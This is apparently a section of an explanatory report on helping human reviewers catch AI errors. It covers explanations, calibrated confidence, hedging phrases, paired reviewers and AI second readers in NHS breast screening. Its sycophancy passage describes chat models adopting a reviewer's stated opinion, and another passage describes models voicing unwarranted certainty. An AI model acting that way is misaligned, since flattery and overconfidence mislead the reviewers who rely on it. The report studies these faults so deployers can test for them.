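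In the quiz tournament, which used language models, Gor and colleagues found that teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. Grounding in the evidence was the only strong predictor of both which explanations players chose and whether the AI was right. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so the better ones may have accompanied easier questions.

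Explanations take time to read, but a deployer can quickly test whether they are likely to be worth that time. It can time a few reviewers judging cases from scratch and others using the AI's explanations to check its answers, including some wrong ones. If the times are similar, the explanations probably won't help. If checking is much faster, the deployer can show explanations to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and give everyone the same mix of correct recommendations and planted errors. If the half with explanations accepts more of both, the explanations have made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. If reviewers will see the AI's confidence at work, both halves should see it in the test, because explanations in Bansal's study gave no benefit beyond showing confidence.

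### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 90% of the answers that a calibrated tool gives with 90% confidence are correct. The table shows three imaginary tools that are each right on 150 of the same 200 scans.

| Tool | Stated confidence | Scans | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| A | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| B | 75% | 200 | 150 |
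| C | 95% | 200 | 150 |

Tools A and B are both calibrated, but only A's score helps a radiologist decide which scans to check. If she has time to check 100 scans closely, she can choose A's low-confidence scans, which contain 40 of its 50 errors. With B or C, the 100 scans she checks would contain about 25 errors. Tool C is also overconfident, because its score implies 10 errors when there are 50. A deployer can correct C's figure to 75% by comparing past scores with past results, but C would still be no better than B for choosing which scans to check.

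Bansal and colleagues found that their model's raw scores were poorly calibrated, so they adjusted them in this way before showing them to anyone. The AI systems in the quiz tournament reported their confidence without a common standard. When asked which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Those systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have replaced, but Xu's experiment found a similar weakness in GPT-5-mini.

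A confidence score takes only a moment to read. Its main drawback is under-reliance, because a reviewer may reject an answer just because its score is low. Tool A is right on 60 of its 100 low-confidence scans, so a radiologist who rejected them all would make 60 errors where the tool made 40. Before any reviewer sees the score, a deployer can test it on several hundred cases with known answers by grouping the cases by stated confidence and counting how many the tool got right in each group.

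### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots usually express doubt in phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that opened with a given phrase. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Because these phrases affect whether people rely on an answer, it matters whether the phrases match the model's accuracy.

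*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect decisions. The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

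| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. This seems to be mainly because people followed fewer wrong answers. But people who saw these hedges were still only about as accurate as people who had no AI. General hedges had weaker effects that were not significant.

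The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedge was no sign that the answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on those with one (75.7%). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers might help more.

The hedges did not slow people down overall, but first-person hedges made them less willing to use the system. Under-reliance is a bigger concern outside the experiment. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so being more sceptical did people little harm. If a tool is right in 95% of cases, a similar drop in agreement could easily cause more errors than it prevents.

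Models' own hedges are less reliable than a deployer would want. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to include a phrase showing how sure they were. When GPT-4o's wording expressed complete or near-complete certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time overall, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was wrong 49% of the time when its wording was this certain. GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but bilingual participants were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. A hospital that tests a model's wording in one language therefore can't assume that the wording will work in another.

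Rathi and colleagues also note that models rarely express confidence unless prompted to, and that people rely on a plain statement even more than on one that claims certainty. Leaving out hedges therefore affects how much people rely on the advice.

The models in that experiment date from 2024. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites 2025 research that found models still hedged little because they favoured helpful, decisive answers. It also cites other work from 2025 that improved models' hedging through further training. The problem therefore persisted after the first chatbots, but its size may differ considerably between current models.

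In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual words or parts of words agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own answers, than people who saw it marked on larger units. Detailed marks meant as a warning may instead reassure people, perhaps because most words in an answer are unmarked.

To test an AI's hedges, a deployer has to assign each one a probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a collection of answers written at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to a refusal to answer, and then rated by people. A hospital could ask its own radiologists how likely an answer is to be right when the model writes "probably" or "it seems". It could then compare their average estimate for each phrase with the model's accuracy when it uses that phrase.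 If radiologists take "probably" to mean 80% and the model is right 60% of the time, the hospital can change the wording or show a number instead.

### An AI that agrees with the reviewer

A radiologist might ask a chat model, "I think this is calcium. Do you agree?" Some models tend to adopt the user's opinion, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The radiologist may then mistake her own view, repeated back to her, for a second opinion.

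An AI's agreement is less useful to a radiologist when the AI sees her opinion first and sometimes adopts it. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, she is right on 70 and the AI on 80, with unrelated errors. If they judge separately, both are right on 56 cases and both wrong on 6, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. The AI also contradicts 24 of her 30 errors. Now suppose the AI sees her opinion first and adopts it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. They agree on 81 cases instead of 62, but their shared answer is right only 78% of the time, and the AI contradicts only 12 of her errors. If it always adopted her opinion, its agreement would be no evidence that she was right. A manager who tracked only the agreement rate would see it rise and might think the tool had improved.

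The quiz tournament suggests that people give agreement a lot of weight. Teams missed most of their chances to correct a wrong answer when one of the two AI systems had repeated it, and Gor and colleagues found that skilled teams were especially prone to this. An annotator who watched recordings of the matches attributed 54.8% of the teams' revised answers to agreement between the AIs and only 2.2% to confidence scores. Answers chosen because of agreement were always right, so the teams had good reason to value it. But the tournament did not compare AIs that knew a team's answer with AIs that didn't, so it shows how much confirmation can influence people but not how much harm sycophancy does in practice.

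The simplest way to keep a reviewer's opinion from influencing the model is to have the model answer before it receives that opinion. This matters most in workflows that ask reviewers to judge first, a form of cognitive forcing meant to protect them from the AI's influence. If the software passes the radiologist's first reading to the model along with the scan, that reading may influence the model's answer. The hospital should still give the model relevant facts, such as the patient's fall the day before, because withholding them would produce worse advice. Separating facts from opinions takes some extra work when reviewers write free-form notes.

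The deployer can test for sycophancy without reviewers by running each of a few hundred cases with known answers three times, once with no opinion in the prompt, once with a correct opinion and once with a wrong one. The measure of sycophancy is the share of the model's correct answers that it abandons when the prompt includes a wrong opinion. A fourth run should add real evidence against the model's first answer, such as an earlier scan, because a model that never changes its answer would pass the first three runs but would be a poor adviser.

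### Recommending, analysing or arguing the other side

An AI can also help without recommending an answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for the AI in an experiment in which 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants answered first, then saw the AI's contribution and could revise their answers.

As a recommender, the AI gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyst, it showed the evidence for and against every category and marked two as likely, without choosing between them. As a devil's advocate, it showed only evidence against the person's first answer and suggested an alternative, even when its prediction matched the person's. People alone were right about 80% of the time. Half of the groups worked with an AI that was 90% accurate and half with one that was 65% accurate,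 and the researchers told them how accurate their AI was.

| | AI 90% accurate | AI 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with the recommender | Highest with the analyst, but significantly higher only than with the devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyst | Higher with the recommender than with either other role |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with the recommender | Highest with the devil's advocate |

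On this evidence, an AI that is more accurate than its users should give recommendations, while a less accurate one may do better to offer analysis. The devil's advocate made people doubt correct answers as well as wrong ones. Because it objected every time, people couldn't tell from an objection alone whether the AI's own prediction differed from theirs. Agreement from a sycophantic model is equally uninformative. With the more accurate AI, people found the devil's advocate more demanding than the analyst, and they were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy.

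The over-reliance results need caution. The more accurate AI was right on 90% of the 20 news items, so its results depend on how people handled the two it got wrong. The measure also counted every wrong final answer on an item the AI had misjudged as over-reliance, even if the person had chosen a different wrong category than the AI had. Each combination of role and accuracy had only a little over 20 participants.

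The AIs in the experiment were simple text classifiers, and a language model can analyse options in much more depth. But listing alternatives does not guarantee that people compare them, since workers in Xu's study tended to favour the first of the two answers they saw. Ma and colleagues suggest having the AI recommend an option when its confidence is high and analyse the options when it is low. This would work only if the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and Bansal's similar scheme for explanations did not raise accuracy.

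An aid can offer even less, telling people only that a decision is important. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games the AI showed the best move at critical moments, and in others it only flagged those moments as critical. Showing the move helped more at that point, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Flags helped less at first but also improved later moves. A flag alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move, but gave weaker players less. However, chess programs recognise critical positions extremely well, and few workplace tools can identify important cases as reliably.

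Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that direct answers from AI were associated with greater reliance over time. People who had come to rely on the AI were then less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

A deployer choosing between roles should first find out whether the AI or its reviewers are more accurate on the relevant cases. It can then assign reviewers to the roles at random, include far more than two wrong answers in the test, and record the reviewers' time and errors. The test should end with some cases that reviewers judge without the AI, because measuring only the moves the AI helped with would have missed the mistakes the chess players made after seeing the best move.

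## Adding a second human reviewer

The changes described so far, such as showing evidence or asking for the reviewer's own judgement first, are meant to help a single reviewer catch more of the AI's mistakes. An organisation can also have a second person check the same recommendation. Engineers apply this principle, called redundancy, to machine parts, which can fail independently. It works less well with people, because two reviewers tend to miss the same errors and each may take less care knowing that the other is also checking.

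### How many errors two reviewers miss

Suppose a radiologist misses 40% of the tool's errors. If a colleague also misses 40% and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. In practice their misses will be related. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p, the share of errors that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 28%. The colleague then catches only 30% of the errors that the radiologist let through, although she catches 60% of errors overall.

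If sharing the task also makes each radiologist careless enough to miss 60% of errors, 48% of errors get past both. That is worse than one careful radiologist working alone, who misses 40%. The table shows the share of errors that both miss.

| Each reviewer's miss rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 22% | 28% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 38% | 44% |
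| 60% | 36% | 42% | 48% | 54% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair does worse than one careful reviewer once each person's miss rate passes about 52%. If their misses are unrelated, the threshold is about 63%. Both figures assume that either reviewer can stop the recommendation by objecting.

The difference between easy and hard cases can alone produce a sizeable correlation between two reviewers' misses. Suppose half of the tool's errors are easy and half are hard, and each radiologist misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each still misses 40% overall, but 25% of the errors get past both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38.

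The correlation can rise further if both radiologists see the same AI advice, or if shared training taught them both a rule of thumb that fails on some scans. It is also likely to rise when the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict. If she always copied that verdict, the correlation would be 1 and she would catch none of the first reviewer's errors.

Adding still more people can make review less reliable. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three are then more reliable than one person, but large crews are less reliable. Suppose one person catches 90% of errors, and each added person lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points. If they miss errors independently, two people together catch about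 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%.

### Pairs of students and pilots

Psychologists had reasons to expect that a second person could either help or hurt performance. People often work harder at simple, well-practised tasks when others are present. But sharing a task can lead people to put in less effort, which is called social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when trying to spot brief flashes on a screen.

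To find out which effect was stronger with an automated aid, Skitka ran a second experiment with the flight simulation described earlier. The 144 students formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. Both students in a pair were responsible for monitoring the gauges and the map. The pilot also flew the aircraft and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

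On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size did not significantly affect either figure. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference either.

The result is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If one student missed about 31% of the unannounced events and the partners' misses were unrelated, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six events on average. Given how much the scores varied, an experiment of this size would very probably have detected a gain that large, but it could easily have missed a gain of half an error. The co-pilot was less than a full second reviewer, because she had other work and could not respond to an event without telling the pilot. Skitka did not record who checked what, so the experiment cannot show whether the students loafed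 or the co-pilots were busy.

Teaching students about omission and commission errors, and how to prevent them, reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of events they missed. Students told only that they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong ones. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement, and those who also received the training followed 2.59. This may be because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing reminds them to check when the aid fails to announce an event.

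A companion study of professional aircrews, *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 2001), found that automation bias persisted in crews, and that neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify had an effect. When shown a false engine-fire warning, crews also had what the researchers call phantom memory, in which pilots remember confirming signs that were not there. According to Skitka, the study had no equivalent group of pilots working alone, so it is weaker evidence about what the second pilot added. But it shows that professional crews can make these errors, and it casts doubt on whether experienced staff would benefit from training as the students did.

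### Measuring the loss of effort

In a 2016 experiment, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey of the Technical University of Berlin recorded how often people checked an automated system's reports. They gave 36 people, nearly all of them students, three tasks from a simulated chemical plant. One task was to supervise a system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and what the system planned to do, such as lower the temperature. Participants could verify each report by clicking on two readings. Some participants did all three tasks alone. The others did two alone but shared the supervision with a partner at the next desk, and knew that the researchers would judge only the pair's joint result on that task. A partition stopped partners from seeing each other's screens.

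| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person with a partner | 85 |
| At least one member of the pair | 125 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter fewer reports than people working alone. They checked slightly less as the 48 minutes went on, while people working alone checked more. If each partner had checked as often as a person working alone, and had chosen reports independently, the pair would have covered about 137 reports. Loafing removed about half of a second person's potential benefit.

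Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the gain from a second person, because pairs did not check significantly more reports (125) than people working alone (112). That conclusion goes further than the data, because the experiment was too small to tell whether the pairs' 40% reduction in unchecked reports, from 32 to 19, was due to chance. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured whether people checked the reports but not whether they caught errors.

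Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), filled that gap with two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The team's combined performance was no better than one person's. A loss of that size would cut each radiologist's catch rate from 60% to 45%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 43% of the errors would get past both of them, slightly more than the 40% that one would miss alone.

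Another group in the 2018 experiments worked in pairs but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as often, and found about as many failures, as people working alone, and the pair then did better than one person. This fits a common explanation of social loafing, that people make an effort on a shared task only if they expect their own contribution to matter. Loafing therefore depends on how an organisation sets up the work. A hospital that records one joint verdict for two radiologists recreates the condition in which people loafed. Recording their verdicts separately and telling each radiologist how many errors she caught comes closer to the condition with individual feedback.

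### Checking after someone else

Many double checks happen in sequence, so the second person may know what the first one decided. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this with people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarises the results. People in second position could see that the person before them made almost no mistakes. Over time they checked less often, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone. A reliable first reviewer can therefore have the same effect on the second as a reliable machine has on its operator.

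An organisation can make the check blind by hiding the first verdict. This prevents copying and stops the second reviewer from learning how good the first one is. It does not prevent loafing, since the partners in the 2016 experiment could not see each other's results and still checked less. Blinding can also be hard to arrange. If a senior radiologist receives only the scans that a colleague has approved, she knows the verdict on each one. To hide it, the hospital would have to mix in scans that the colleague rejected, and pay for reading those twice as well.

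One set of experiments contradicts the rest. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied people who look for hidden flaws in metal parts without damaging them. The 84 participants, 63 of them trainees, evaluated inspection images that contained real defects. Those who believed that someone else would repeat their work made as much effort as people working alone. Those who went second, after a colleague described as more experienced, did better, although Bertović had predicted that they would slacken. She suggests that some of them may have worked harder to make up for the other person, which psychologists call social compensation, but she points to limitations of the method.

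Her participants knew their predecessor only by reputation, while Cymek and Manzey's saw one nearly flawless result after another. People may check less when they have seen a colleague's accuracy for themselves than when they have only been told about it. Her participants were also trained in the field, and may have cared more about the result than students in a simulated chemical plant. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but the conflicting findings are a good reason for an organisation to measure loafing among its own staff before assuming that it occurs.

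A person who reviews an AI's output is already a second checker, so some of this may apply even with only one human reviewer. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this by having 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, soldering faults and cracked components. The pictures were blurred, and the students moved a small window across each one to sharpen it, which let the researchers record where they looked. Half of the students worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks where it had found defects. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter had no mark.

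Students who worked after the robot found 3.30 of those five defects on average, while students working alone found 4.23. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, spent about the same time and reported similar effort. The students with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them, which a record of viewing time would not show.

The difference in detection is less certain than it appears. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Cymek and colleagues interpret the result as possible social loafing, but the red marks may instead have drawn attention away from the rest of the board. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a group that saw the same marks with no mention of a robot partner.

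Even with this loss of attention, the human check was worthwhile. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and students checking its work caught two-thirds of those it missed, though fewer than students working alone would have caught. If the students also accepted the robot's correct marks, together they found about 94 defects. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects, or 77.

### From simple automation to current AI

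None of these experiments had two people review the output of a language model. The automation was simulated, and the robot did not actually inspect the boards. Cymek and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest with a robot because people tend to treat robots as social partners, and they recommend testing whether people also loaf when working with AI that has no body.

The most important difference is probably how reliably a check catches mistakes. In the simulated chemical plant, a reviewer could tell whether the AI was right by clicking on two readings, so one diligent person was enough and the danger was that neither would look. A loan officer who carefully checks a chatbot's summary of an applicant's finances may still accept a mistake, and her colleague may accept it for the same reasons. Correlation between reviewers is therefore likely to be a bigger problem with current AI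 than it was in Berlin. Individual feedback would not remove it, because the same convincing argument can fool two conscientious people.

The incentive to loaf may also be stronger. Checking a report in the plant took a few seconds, while checking an AI's answer can take as long as doing the task, so a reviewer who leaves it to her colleague saves much more work. On the other hand, professionals usually sign their decisions, so their individual contributions are easier to identify than those of students who shared a score. Several Berlin experiments have found that people check less when a partner shares the task, and this probably applies to AI review in some form. However, the 25% drop in the 2018 experiments is not a reliable estimate for a hospital or a bank.

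### When a second reviewer is worth the cost

If neither reviewer changes her behaviour because of the other, the formula for shared misses gives a simple result. Adding the second reviewer catches an extra share of the AI's errors equal to

p − [p² + ρp(1 − p)] = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

Adding a second reviewer of the same ability helps most when each reviewer misses half of the errors. The benefit is small when each misses very few, because little is left to catch, and equally small when each misses nearly all of them, because the second reviewer will miss nearly everything the first missed. If each misses 95%, the second catches at most another 4.75% of the errors. An organisation in that position would do better to improve the review itself, for example by showing reviewers evidence they can check quickly.

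The second reviewer will also reject some correct recommendations that the first accepted. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and m the share of errors that both reviewers miss, including the effect of any loafing. Let r₁ and r₂ be the shares of correct recommendations that one reviewer and two reviewers reject. A second reviewer is worth having when

q(p − m)L > c + (1 − q)(r₂ − r₁)W,

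where L is the harm from an error that gets through, W the harm from rejecting a correct recommendation, and c the cost of one extra review, all in the same unit.

Suppose a tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and each radiologist misses 40% of its errors and rejects 5% of its correct answers, with a correlation of 0.5 between two radiologists for both kinds of mistake. One radiologist lets 20 errors through and rejects about 48 correct answers, while two let 14 through and reject about 70. The second reading stops six more errors but wrongly rejects about 23 more correct answers, so an error that gets through must be nearly four times as harmful as a wrong rejection before the second reading does more good than harm. The benefit must also justify the time, which at four minutes a scan is 67 hours, or 11 hours for each additional error stopped. If working in a pair leads each radiologist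 to miss 50% of errors instead of 40%, the pair stops only about one more error than a radiologist working alone would, for the same 67 hours.

On these numbers, it makes sense to use the second reviewer selectively. If the hospital can pick out 200 scans that contain 30 of the 50 errors, a second reading of those alone stops three to four more errors, adds about four wrong rejections and takes 13 hours. The hospital could also look for a second reviewer whose mistakes differ from the first radiologist's, such as someone with different training or someone who reads the scan without the tool's output. If the second reviewer is no worse at the task, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 means she catches 1.5 times as many extra errors.

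An organisation can use seeded errors to estimate both the correlation between two reviewers' misses and the amount of loafing. For the correlation, two reviewers judge the same errors without seeing each other's verdicts, and the organisation counts how many each misses and how many both miss. If each misses 40 of 100 and both miss 28, the correlation is (0.28 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.5. A hundred seeded errors give only a rough answer. In this example, the second reviewer caught 12 of the 40 errors the first missed, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 45%. To measure loafing, the organisation can randomly assign weeks to single or double review, tell reviewers which is which, and compare each person's catch rate in the two.

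## Using AI as one of two readers and settling disagreements

The second reviewer can also be an AI, with people settling its disagreements with the human reader. Most of the evidence on this arrangement comes from breast screening. European programmes already have two people read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and researchers can later find out which women had cancer. In screening, the second reader is a person or AI that judges a case another reader has judged or is judging.

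### From two readings to a recall

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years. Two trained readers each decide whether to recall a woman for further tests or let her wait for her next routine screen. Some centres send a case to arbitration only when the readers disagree. Others send every case that either reader wants to recall, so arbitrators can also overturn a recall that both readers agreed on.

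When two people would normally read each mammogram, an AI can replace the second reader. It can also read first and leave a person to check its marks, although wrong suggestions can mislead even experienced radiologists. Or it can sort the mammograms so that one person reads those it scores as low risk and two people read the rest. Sorting saves the most work on easy cases, but if the AI scores a cancer as low risk, only one person has a chance to catch it.

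### Replacing the second reader in the NHS

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the first of these arrangements on the records of 50,000 women from two London centres. The AI, made by Google, could not process 8.7% of the records, including those of women with breast implants, and 45,602 remained in the analysis. The researchers compared the decisions of the two original readers with those of the first reader and the AI. Together, the two versions produced 8,732 cases for arbitration, and 22 readers working in pairs made a new decision on each. Each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then saw the first-round opinions and any boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. In the confirmation tree described earlier, by contrast, the person who settles a disagreement never sees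 the AI's answer.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers flagged (not the d′ of signal detection theory), and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they cleared.

| | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity before arbitration | 91.3% | 88.2% |
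| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens after a clear result, and cancers found at the next screen three years later. After arbitration, the AI version was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, meaning the data ruled out a drop of more than five percentage points, a margin set in advance. Its small lead in sensitivity could be due to chance. Five points is a loose margin for specificity, since a drop that large would more than double false recalls, but the data also ruled out a drop of even half a point.

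A companion paper by Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, covers 115,973 women from five NHS services. Replacing the second reader with AI would have cut the number of human reads before arbitration by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943, but raised the number of arbitration reads by 60.3%, from 7,740 to 12,408. If one arbitration took as long as five ordinary reads, total reading time would have fallen by 32%.

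Kelly's team also reports that the AI would have raised cancer detection by 17.7%. That figure comes from a simulation that stops before arbitration and counts a cancer as detected if either reader flagged it. In the study with real arbitrators, the AI version's sensitivity was almost ten points higher before arbitration but about one point higher after it, so arbitration might also remove most of the simulated gain.

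The AI found different cancers from a human second reader. In the simulation, a person and the AI together flagged 231 cancers that two people missed, and missed 40 that two people flagged. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a different AI and human readers had disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, while those that people missed had a median size of 21 mm. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a radiologist and an AI miss fewer of the same cancers than two radiologists do.

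### Following 10,000 women

One of Warren's two centres sends only disagreements to arbitration. The flow below shows the centre's published results scaled to 10,000 women, about 152 of whom would have a cancer diagnosed within 39 months.

| Per 10,000 women | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reads before arbitration | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Both readers recall | 325 | 155 |
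| Readers disagree, so the case goes to arbitration | 385 | 940 |
| Women recalled in the end | 430 | 365 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 73 | 76 |

With the AI as second reader, one person and the AI each read all 10,000 mammograms. Both clear about 8,905 women, who get no further review, and both recall about 155, who go straight to further tests. A pair of arbitrators considers the other 940, recalls about 210 and dismisses about 730. About 23 of the dismissed women have a cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Three or four of those are cancers that the original screening found, six or seven are interval cancers, and 13 are found at the next screen.

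Arbitration more than doubles, partly because the AI recalls more women than a typical first reader does. Another likely reason is that the human second reader at this centre could see the first reader's decision, which encourages agreement, while the AI could not.

If each arbitration takes as long as five reads, the AI version needs the equivalent of about 14,700 reads instead of 21,900, a saving of 33%. Warren and colleagues report savings of 36% for this centre and 44% for the other, but their counts give 33% and 34% under the same assumption. The saving at this centre falls to about 30% after allowing for women whose mammograms the AI cannot process, who would still need two human readers. The saving comes from reading rather than arbitration, and some services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate. Such a service could reduce its radiographers' workload but overload its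 radiologists.

The amount of arbitration depends heavily on the AI's threshold, the score above which it recommends a recall. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. With a threshold chosen using data from around 2016, it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been live, arbitrators would have had far more cases than planned during those two weeks. A service should therefore test the AI on current cases, without letting it affect care, before removing any human reader.

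### The cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Arbitrators in Warren's study considered 3,124 cases in which the AI had recalled a woman who did not have cancer, and correctly overruled it in 2,307 (73.8%). They also overruled it on 93 women who did have cancer. Screening had originally found 13 of those cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screen.

The AI's apparent ability to find cancers early mostly disappeared during arbitration. Of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, the first reader or the AI had flagged 124, and arbitrators kept 31 of these. Two human readers had flagged 51, and arbitrators kept 21.

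The arbitrators had good reason not to simply trust the AI. To recall the 93 women who were later diagnosed with cancer, they would have had to recall all 2,400 whom they dismissed against the AI's advice, or about 26 women for every cancer. Their actual recalls found one cancer for every five women. Not all of the 93 recalls would have led to a diagnosis, either. The researchers could locate the cancer on the images for 84 of these women. The AI had marked only the cancer in 24 of them, the cancer along with other areas in 20, one cancer but not another in four, and the wrong place in 36. An arbitrator who dismisses a box around healthy tissue has judged the evidence correctly, even if a cancer appears elsewhere in the breast two years later.

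The 24 women with a single, correct mark are the more troubling cases. Arbitrators may have dismissed these findings because they saw no change from the previous images. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women in the AI version's arbitrations, and the readers knew that the AI did not use earlier images. The AI also showed its boxes without a score or a reason, so a faint suspicion looked the same as a strong one. Twelve of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards said that the AI raised too many alarms about calcifications, the specks of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. Readers who have dismissed many such alarms may dismiss a correct one too.

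A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD gives some evidence that arbitrators discount an AI's opinion more than a colleague's. Two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram independently, and anything that any of them flagged went to a consensus discussion. One radiologist plus the AI led to 261 detected cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to the review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The discussion led to a recall for 14.2% of the women whom one radiologist had flagged but only 4.6% of those whom the AI had flagged, according to AuntMinnie's news report *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist.

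These percentages imply about ten confirmed cancers for every 1,000 flags from the AI and five for every 1,000 from a single radiologist. Doctors therefore recalled fewer women on the AI's flags, even though those flags found more cancers. The researchers took this as a sign that the radiologists relied on the AI less than on each other. The figures don't show how many of the women dismissed after discussion had cancer, because the follow-up was still to come. In the NHS study, which did have that follow-up, 3.9% of the women whom arbitrators dismissed against the AI's advice were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women. That risk is too low to justify recalling them all, but it might justify screening them again in less than three years, and Warren and colleagues suggest earlier follow-up for some groups as an alternative.

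### Checking a first read by an AI or a colleague

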